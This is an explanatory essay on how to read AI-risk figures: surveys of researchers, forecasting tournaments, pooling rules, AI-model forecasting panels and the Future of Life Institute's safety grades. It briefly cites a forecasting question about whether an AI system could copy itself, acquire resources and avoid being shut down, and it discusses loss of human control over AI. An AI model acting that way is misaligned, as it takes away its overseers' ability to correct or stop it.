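Other biases may push the answers in different directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average to the 2023 survey, and those who replied gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Margaret Mitchell suspects that junior people have more time for surveys, though Grace and colleagues found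 that seniority made little difference to the answers on extremely bad outcomes.

Scientific American also reports complaints about the questions. Dietterich objects that respondents had to assume somebody will build machines that outperform humans at everything. That is true of the general question but not of the three extinction questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, says that the survey never specified how extinction would come about. He is right about two of the three extinction questions. The other, about loss of control, gives only a broad cause.

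Critics also point to the survey's funders, which include Open Philanthropy (Carlsmith's former employer) and other backers of effective altruism. Grace answers that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She has also written an essay of counterarguments to the case for extinction risk from AI. Funders may influence which surveys get run more than how people answer them, and a reader can't detect that influence from a response rate.

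### Five percent of what?

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and at least half gave 5% or less. It is easily misread as "5% of researchers think AI will wipe us out", which is a claim about how many people hold a view. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. Respondents were not asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether extinction will happen.

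IFLScience made a smaller mistake when it called the 5% a mean. The mean on the AI-advances question was 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers raised the mean but not the median. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* said that "over 1,500" researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%. That number probably comes from the 58% of respondents, nearly 1,600 people, who answered 5% or more. Some of them answered far more, so BroBible presented a wide range of answers as a single shared estimate.

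Sceptics make a version of this mistake too. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers with an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" (Tech Brew, 2025). Existential risk seldom came up. The team's article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK), answers that the survey "suggests not". *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (Intelligibberish, 2026), from a weaker source, went further.

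The two surveys are compatible, because a person can worry most about fake videos and still think there is a 10% chance of extinction. In Grace's survey, 86% of the people asked said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list. An open question shows what comes to mind first without suggesting extinction to people who weren't thinking about it, but it can't show how likely they would think extinction is if asked. The UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts, which has an obvious interest in the comparison.

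### Lightning, and one in how many?

Elicitation is the procedure for getting a person to express a judgement as a number. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested how much the procedure matters in an experiment they reported in 2023, along with the results of a forecasting tournament. They asked college graduates for the chance of extinction in two ways. The first simply asked for a probability. The second told people how unlikely certain rare events are, with death by lightning put at 1 in 300,000, before they gave their own answer in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the second method gave answers for AI that were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude, or almost a factor of a million. Areduction by a full factor of a million would turn an answer of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

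The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which had the larger effect. Either could matter. Someone who has just read about lightning may feel that extinction by AI should be rarer than that. Someone filling in a percentage tends to think in whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1, whereas someone filling in "1 in X" can easily add three more zeros.

Grace doubts that her respondents had the same problem. She argues that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or much more, and it would be strange if they were also trying to express a tiny chance. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably encountered other small probabilities while doing so, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. She adds that, as far as she knows, nobody has replicated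 the effect, and that even if it is real, the lower answers are not necessarily better.

Her first argument assumes that people have a number in mind before anyone asks. Many may have only a vague sense that the risk is small but real, in which case the format helps to produce the number they give. Her other points are stronger, and technical training may protect researchers to some extent. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but still count the experiment among their reasons for not treating survey answers as an accurate guide.

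AI researchers' forecasts in the survey depended heavily on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities expected it in 34. The wording of the milestone mattered even more. Combined answers gave an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 that they could do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a considered opinion.

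*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the dates from Grace's survey correctly but attaches one of them to an event that respondents weren't asked to date. It describes the first milestone as machines that carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, which is a much higher bar. With the review's definition, it seems natural for full automation to come decades later, so readers would find the gap between the two dates less puzzling than it is.

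### Polls taken in a room

Grace's survey is more careful than many polls that make the news. In June 2023 CNN reported that 42% of the chief executives surveyed at a Yale CEO summit said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. That was about 50 of the 119 people who replied. They ran companies in many industries and answered because they were at the summit. "Could" doesn't specify a probability, so an executive who thought the chance was one in a thousand might reasonably have said yes. The other 58% said that it could never happen and that they were not worried, so one answer combined two different opinions. The result is a decent record of the mood at one meeting, but a headline about "42% of CEOs" makes it sound like a finding about business leaders in general.

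*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports such a poll responsibly. The organisers of an event at Harvard University asked the audience a slightly changed version of the AI-advances question. Before the event, the median answer was in the range of 40–60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper lists several reasons for the gap: the audience was self-selected, the wording had changed, respondents chose ranges instead of typing numbers, and the surveys were two years apart. Anyone who quoted the two medians side by side as a sign of rising alarm would be ignoring these differences.

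*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* surveyed language models instead of people, asking 241 models from 33 developers the AI-advances question five times each. Others can repeat the procedure, so it is a reasonable measurement of the models' answers. But it adds little to what is known about the risk, because the models learned from text that people wrote, very likely including news stories about the surveys of researchers.

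### Five things to check

Before quoting a survey figure about AI risk, a reader can look for these in the original report:

1. the population, meaning whom the organisers invited and how they chose them
2. the response rate for the whole survey, using the number of people invited who could be reached
3. the exact wording, including the outcome, any time limit and any assumption the respondents had to make
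4. the format, such as a typed percentage, a choice of ranges, "1 in X" or an open question
5. the number of people who answered that particular question, and whether the others skipped it or never saw it

Informal polls often lack the first two, and a writer who can't find out whom the organisers invited should describe the result as the view of the people who answered. All five are available for the 2023 loss-of-control question. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed authors from six leading AI venues, and 15% replied. Of the 661 who typed in a percentage for this question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

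## Reading a pooled forecast

The 661 researchers behind that 51% each gave a number once, with no debate and no reward for accuracy. Organisers of forecasting tournaments, by contrast, choose people for their expertise or past accuracy, let them debate and revise their forecasts, pay for good ones, and combine the answers into one figure. This pooled forecast looks much more like data than Hubinger's "more than 10%" because it has a sample size, often has a decimal place, and isn't attributed to one person.

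Pooling improves some guesses. In 1906 visitors to a livestock fair in Plymouth guessed how much an ox would weigh once a butcher had dressed it. The statistician Francis Galton collected 787 of the guesses. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the mean was 1,197. The dressed ox weighed 1,198. Some people guessed far too high and others far too low, so their errors mostly cancelled.

Errors cancel like this only if they are independent. Suppose each of n people makes an error of typical size s, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then

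s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 forecasts cuts the typical error to a tenth of one person's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging cuts it only to about 0.71 of one person's, and two people with independent errors would do just as well. In METR's trial of AI tools, the economists and the machine-learning experts forecast almost the same time saving because they were wrong in the same way.

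People who forecast extinction from AI have often read the same arguments, and many know one another, so their errors are probably correlated. Superforecasters became good at questions that are settled within months, but an extinction forecast gives forecasters no feedback to learn from.

### The tournament of 2022

Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the best-known attempt to pool forecasts of extinction, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. They recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economics report that draws on the results, describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Next, superforecasters and experts debated online in separate groups. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group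 for a second round of debate and new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The organisers could pay for accuracy only on questions that would soon have an answer. For longer-term questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In an earlier randomised experiment, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. But it can't penalise a mistake that all the forecasters share.

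These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines would not count, though it would be an existential catastrophe. Some forecasters gave low figures because they thought killing people in very remote places would be hard and of little use to an AI, but that reason doesn't apply to humans losing control.

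Perhaps nobody gave the answer 0.38%, precise as it looks. When an even number of people respond, the median is the midpoint of the two middle answers. If those were 0.25% and 0.5%, the midpoint would be 0.375%, which rounds to 0.38%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario with four input probabilities, one of 20% and three of 10%, that combine to exactly 0.38%. The paper states that such inputs were chosen to be consistent with experts' "guesstimates", but anyone who copied only the table could think the 0.38% had been derived from the four inputs.

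Four months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups, and the AI experts' median forecast for extinction stayed about eight times the superforecasters'. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. Recruitment may explain part of the gap, since about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A single median for all 169 people would have depended on how many the organisers happened to invite from each group, so it is better to quote the groups' medians separately.

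### Bringing the two camps together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The study later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The concerned group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The average of the two is about 10%, which neither group forecast.

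The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go wrong and how badly.

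### What the settled questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

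More recent forecasts show the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

These results weaken the case for preferring 0.38% just because superforecasters have better records, since their records on AI are poor. But the results don't show that 3% is right. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The tournament's more accurate forecasters also did not clearly lean towards high or low estimates of extinction.

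### The choice of pooling rule

The mean and median of the guesses Galton collected were ten pounds apart, so it hardly mattered which he used. For probabilities of catastrophe, the choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose four people give 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The table shows their answers pooled in four ways, before and after one person changes their answer.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest drops to 0.001% | Highest rises to 90% |
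|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.3% | 15.3% | 25.3% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 1.0% | 5.3% |

The geometric mean multiplies the four answers and takes the fourth root. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of those, and converts the result back to a probability. The mean depends mostly on the highest answers, while both geometric means are very sensitive to tiny ones. A single answer of 0% makes both geometric means zero, and a handful of people in the tournament, most of them superforecasters, gave 0% for some kinds of extinction. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, which limits the influence of cranks and also of anyone who has noticed something the rest have missed.

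Researchers can test which rule for combining forecasts would have scored best on past questions about elections or economic data. They can't do this for extinction, so whoever publishes the pooled figure has to choose a rule on other grounds.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in the Future Fund's prize contest, gives a headline risk of 1.6% that depends on the choice of average. Bates gathered people's probabilities for the steps of an argument like Carlsmith's, then had a computer combine randomly drawn answers into many artificial forecasts. About a third of these forecasts were below 1%, and 7.6% of them were above 35%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability. Their ordinary mean is 9.7%, about six times as high. The fund had set 7% as a threshold for its prizes, which lies between the two averages.

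Critics objected that the geometric mean is the wrong rule for somebody who doesn't know whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Out of 200 such worlds, the 100 with the low risk would have about one catastrophe between them, and the other 100 would have about 50. That is 51 in 200, or 25.5%, which is the ordinary mean. The geometric mean is about 7%, and anyone who bet against a catastrophe at those odds would lose money on average.

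The critics are right about the headline, but another point in the essay still holds. Bates warns in the summary that "means are misleading" here and prefers to show the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That can be true even if the fair betting odds are 9.7%, because a few very dangerous possibilities account for most of that figure.

### Newer panels of people and machines

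The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every few months. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. In September the institute added a panel of AI models, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which it introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The table shows each panel's median estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

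| Panel | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's four models, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for 2100. The drop from 12% to 5% could come entirely from asking a different mix of people, so it doesn't show that experts have become less worried. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that of the 277 experts surveyed in the summer of 2025, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at think tanks.

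The Forecasting Research Institute has itself misread a LEAP answer. The question asked panellists to predict how other panellists would later judge AI progress, which is easily confused with predicting the progress itself. The institute revised its launch report after a blogger, titotal, pointed out the error.

Another panel produced much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The 272 participants rated 24 risks, from misinformation to loss of control. As MIT FutureTech explains, each participant spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025–2030, and the researchers averaged the points. The averages put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 5% for every risk.

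Those averages can't be compared directly with LEAP's 0.3%, because the panels may not have meant the same thing by a catastrophe, and one figure is a mean and the other a median. If nine experts give the top level no points and a tenth gives it 60, the mean is 6% and the median is zero. People given five boxes may also put a few points in each, much as the answer format seemed to matter in Karger's lightning experiment. The figures are also hard to add up. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be about 71%, but nobody on the panel was asked to consider that combined chance.

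IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* compares the results with a common risk-management rule that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable". Opinions vary so widely that the choice between a mean and a median could determine whether a risk reaches that threshold.

### Whether a machine's forecast is a judgement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each week, every model searches the web independently and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

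For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, so the two middle forecasts add up to 12% and the mean of all four is 5.25%. The pooling rule matters less here than in the example of the four people. But four models from two companies, trained on much the same text, may well share their mistakes.

Models can also pick up human mistakes from the web. The institute's launch post misreports Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades. A model that researches the question may find that sentence, along with LEAP's medians and other people's p(doom) estimates.

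AI models are now excellent forecasters of ordinary events. In July 2026 they reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test the institute runs. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the scores were statistically indistinguishable. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the human baseline came from a single exercise in 2024, and that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data helps. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its points about this benchmark are fair. By November, Alexander (2026) could write in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, and that the next task is to learn how this success "decays" on other kinds of question.

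ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and databases, according to Epoch AI, so a good score is little evidence that a model can forecast a catastrophe that has never happened. Like the survey of 241 language models, AIRO measures the models' answers reasonably well, but its figure for the risk is still a judgement. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra could search the same web, yet one gave a probability five times the other's, and neither made an identifiable error.

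Because AIRO runs weekly, its figures also need a date. Harford calls it the "Automatic AI Risks Outlook" and puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at less than 5%, while the launch post puts it at 6%. He may have looked at a later run. Harford points out that AIRO has the advantage of also forecasting smaller losses of money and life. People will be able to check these forecasts, and may learn something about the larger risks from the results.

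### What to ask for beyond the headline

A reader using a pooled forecast should look first for the individual answers, or at least the range covering the middle half of them. If the answers form two clusters, as they did among the 22 people in 2023, reporting both clusters is more informative than reporting any figure in between. With the individual answers, the reader can also try another pooling rule. If the conclusion changes, an article citing the forecast should name the rule the organisers used, and it is worth asking whether they chose that rule before they saw the results.

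The forecasters' written reasons show what would change their minds. LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. A reader with a view on that question has a reason to lean towards one group, which the median alone doesn't provide.

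Past accuracy matters most when the earlier questions resemble the new one. For AI risk, those are questions about AI progress and accidents caused by AI. LEAP asked how likely it is that, by 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035, so their judgement on this question may be tested within ten years.

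## Taking apart a safety grade for an AI company

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ for safety in July 2026, in the summer edition of its AI Safety Index, which covers nine companies. No future event will settle whether Anthropic deserved that grade, whereas LEAP's forecasters may know by 2035 whether an AI-driven event has killed 50 people. The institute describes its method at length and publishes the evidence its reviewers used, so a reader can trace a grade most of the way back to the opinions behind it.

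### From evidence to a score

The institute's staff chose 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. They sorted these into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. The seven reviewers, all volunteers, then gave each company one letter grade in each of their assigned domains. The institute assigned domains by expertise, so not every reviewer graded all six.

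The indicators have no grades of their own. A reviewer looks at the four to ten indicators in a domain and decides how much each should count, since the institute sets no fixed weights within a domain. The institute converts the letters into numbers and averages them twice:

score = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) / 6

Each D is the average of the reviewers' grades in one domain. Weighting the six domains equally is also a choice, and other weights could change the ranking. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four, but each domain counts for a sixth of the score.

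Reviewers use a short scale for each domain. For existential safety, a C means a "basic strategy" with limited technical or measurable safeguards, and a D means a weak one with vague or incomplete plans. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same plan is basic or weak. The scale is also absolute, so low grades for every company could mean that the companies are doing badly, that the standard is demanding, or both.

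Reviewers have to rely more on judgement when evidence is missing. Companies control what they disclose, and the institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Under governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F. The institute also let reviewers decide how an American company's voluntary promise compares with a Chinese draft law that companies already expect to follow.

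### Indicators that take a position

Two of the ten indicators under information sharing concern the institute's own projects. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The indicator's definition describes the statement as an open letter from a broad coalition and does not mention the institute. Elsewhere the same report calls it "the FLI's superintelligence statement", and Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reports that the institute enlisted signatories such as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

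The institute doesn't publish how much these two items matter. As a rough estimate, if a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on one of them would raise the domain grade by 0.4 and the overall score by about 0.07. If all the reviewers did that, endorsing the statement could raise Anthropic's score from 2.66 to 2.73, enough for a B-. In practice the reviewers seem to have given these items little weight. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither, yet both got a D for information sharing.

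The grading scale for this domain probably matters more. To earn an A, a company must disclose a lot and advocate "publicly and legislatively" for stronger safety standards. A company that published everything but lobbied against new laws would not meet that description. Lobbying may well belong in a safety grade, but readers of the scorecard would not expect it under "Information Sharing". The reviewers' grading sheet calls the domain "Information Sharing and Public Messaging".

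Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights (the numbers inside a trained model) so that anyone can run and modify the models. The objection is partly right, because an indicator under current harms treats the release of weights as a weakness, on the grounds that users can then remove the safeguards. But an indicator under existential safety credits the same releases with giving outside researchers "de facto deep access". The reviewers had to decide which consideration was stronger, and gave Mistral an F in both domains.

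### When the test results are equal

The index does contain measurements. Under current harms, the reviewers saw results on four sets of standard safety tests for every company except Meta, for which none were available. The table compares Google DeepMind with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
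| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | 57.7 | 47.1 |
| Reviewers' grade for current harms | C | F |

The two companies tie on three sets of tests and xAI does better on the fourth, but xAI's grade is two letters lower. The other five indicators in the domain must explain the gap. Reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. That is a good reason for a low grade, and the tests would not have detected it. But it means that the reviewers' judgement decided the grade, and a reader who knows that safety tests went into it could easily assume that the tests did.

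The test results involve choices too. HELM Safety consists of five tests, but DeepMind's 0.87 is the average of four. The grading sheet lists its result on the fifth, a test of social bias, as 0.00, and including it would lower the average to 0.70. A zero on a test that accepts only exact answers probably means that the model replied in the wrong format, so there is a case for leaving it out, but the sheet has no note of the omission.

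### How 2.66 becomes a C+

The American scale with plus and minus grades counts a B- as 2.7 and a C+ as 2.3, so Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B-. The institute says only that it uses the American system for "grade boundaries", but it seems to round scores down to the grade below. The last column of the table gives the grade nearest to each summer score, which is a recalculation and not a grade the institute publishes.

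| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Nearest grade, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67, C+ | 2.66, C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31, C+ | 2.28, C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08, C | 2.01, C | C |
| Meta | 1.10, D | 1.32, D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12, D | 0.88, D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98, D- | 0.87, D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17, D | 0.65, F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02, D | 0.47, F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33, F | F |

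All 17 published grades in the table fit the rule of rounding down, including Alibaba Cloud's 0.98, which was 0.02 short of a D. So do the six grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), where Google DeepMind got a D+ for 1.55 and Meta an F for 0.65. The institute appears to round down the domain grades too. For each of the nine companies, the average of the six printed domain letters, converted back into numbers, is 0.06 to 0.31 below the published score. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, some of these averages would probably be above the published score.

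Rounding down is a legitimate convention. A student who needs a 2.7 for an honour, for example, doesn't get it with a 2.66. But rounding down makes the published grades harsher than the ones the reviewers gave. If six of seven reviewers give a B- and the seventh gives a C+, the average is 2.64 and the published grade is a C+.

One of the institute's main findings depends on this rule. The institute reports that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, and treats this as a sign that poor safety is a global problem. If scores were rounded to the nearest grade, only Mistral would fail, missing a D- by 0.02. All three scores would still be worryingly low, but there would no longer be one failure per region. That pattern also depends on which companies the institute included. The institute requires at least one from each region, and Mistral is the only European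 company in the index.

OpenAI's downgrade shows the same problem over time. Its score fell by 0.03 between the Future of Life Institute's winter and summer editions. That took it across the 2.3 cutoff, so its grade dropped from C+ to C and was marked with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, more than twice as much, but it kept its C and got no arrow.

The report also gives OpenAI two different grades, a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the first paragraph of the results. The C+ looks like a leftover from the winter edition. A different rounding rule can't explain it, because rounding to the nearest grade would also have given Anthropic a B-, and the same paragraph gives Anthropic a C+. The text on existential safety says that no company "exceeds C-", which is true but suggests that some company earned a C-, when the best grade in the scorecard is a D+. The best grade in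 this domain was a D in the winter edition, so the leaders' grades rose slightly while the report described the companies as moving backward.

### The missing spread

The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential and doesn't publish how far apart they were, so readers can't tell whether the second decimal of a score is meaningful. Five reviewers who all give a C+ average 2.30. Five who give a D, a C-, a C+, a B- and an A- average 2.28, almost the same, even though they disagree about whether the company is nearly failing or nearly excellent. If the second panel is a fair sample of similar experts, the typical error of its average is about 0.46, so the average from another five experts could easily fall anywhere from a C- to a B-.

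Averaging over six domains reduces this error, though not by much if a strict reviewer is strict in every domain. Strictness matters less when comparing companies within one edition, because a strict reviewer lowers the grades of every company they assess. A reader can therefore trust the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33, especially as Anthropic has the higher letter in all six domains. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud means nothing. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, each score would come from 42 letters, and moving one letter by a single step of 0.3 would change the score by 0.007, so one or two such steps could swap the two companies.

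By the same arithmetic, lowering about four of the 42 letter grades by one step each would account for OpenAI's fall of 0.03. The panel had also changed. Two of the eight winter reviewers had left by the summer, and one new reviewer had joined. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's safety practices may have become slightly worse, but a change this small is no evidence of it.

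Reviewers may need the goodwill of the companies they grade, which is a reason for confidentiality, but the institute could publish the range of grades without names. Even then, the range would only show how much these seven people disagree. The institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. A panel that included sceptics might give existential safety better grades, or refuse to grade it. The reviewers could still be right, but "experts gave the industry a D+ at best" describes what this kind of expert thinks.

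### How reporters described the grades

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most careful account of the summer edition. It explains that the grades are averaged expert assessments, not audit results, and that they don't certify how a model will behave in use. It also correctly reports the best existential-safety grade as a D+.

Other outlets mentioned the evidence but not the people who judged it. The first sentence of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* describes a safety ranking "based on public data and information provided by the companies". The reviewers did read this material, but a reader would think the data alone had produced the ranking. The headline of AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) at least attributes the warning to a think tank.

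Journalists often write "study" instead of "panel". The Independent attributed the winter edition's conclusions to "a new study", although its next sentence mentioned the safety experts. NPR's headline *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) is easier to defend, because it isn't about the grades. According to the institute's report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approach certain danger thresholds. Anyone can check that by comparing the old documents with the new ones, so "finds" is a reasonable verb here, though it would be wrong for a grade such as C+, which is the panel's judgement.

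Each reviewer gave at most 54 grades, one for each of the nine companies in each domain. Axios writes that the reviewers assigned grades "across 37 indicators", which sounds as if each of them gave 37 grades per company, or 333 in all. The mistake is understandable, because the Future of Life Institute's own two-page summary says that the panel assessed the companies "across 37 indicators" and contributed letter grades.

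The biggest overstatement is in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), which opens by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world", according to independent experts. Krishan reports two paragraphs later that the experts compared nine companies and gave the best of them a C+. They graded practices and disclosures, and a company with excellent procedures may still build the most dangerous model because it is ahead of the others. Krishan also repeats the misleading C- for existential safety.

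### Ratings with narrower questions

Other organisations rate AI companies in ways that leave less to a reviewer's discretion. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish, in which a company sets out the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. This makes the rating easier to check, because a second rater needs only the same documents. But the rating doesn't measure whether a company follows its framework.

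SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index also overlap. According to the Future of Life Institute, the index's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. If a company does badly in both, that is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would give, because the two judgements rest partly on the same material.

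AI Lab Watch is a website where one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what companies do to prevent catastrophes. The institute says the site was last updated in September 2025, so anyone who quotes it now should give that date. The site also lists the companies' safety research, and the institute extended this list to May 2026 and used it as an indicator. The extended list has 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

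Anyone can recount the papers on the list, but Stein-Perlman and the institute had to decide which ones to include. They included work that is "plausibly helpful" against large-scale risks and left out papers on hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. The count also doesn't determine the grade. Google DeepMind has 12 more publications than OpenAI, but the reviewers gave it a lower mark for existential safety, a D compared with OpenAI's D+.

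The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University started in 2023, comes closest to a grading that others can repeat. For its first edition, two researchers separately answered 100 yes-or-no questions about each of ten developers, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its model. They agreed about 85% of the time and settled the remaining cases together. The AI Safety Index does not publish how often its reviewers agree.

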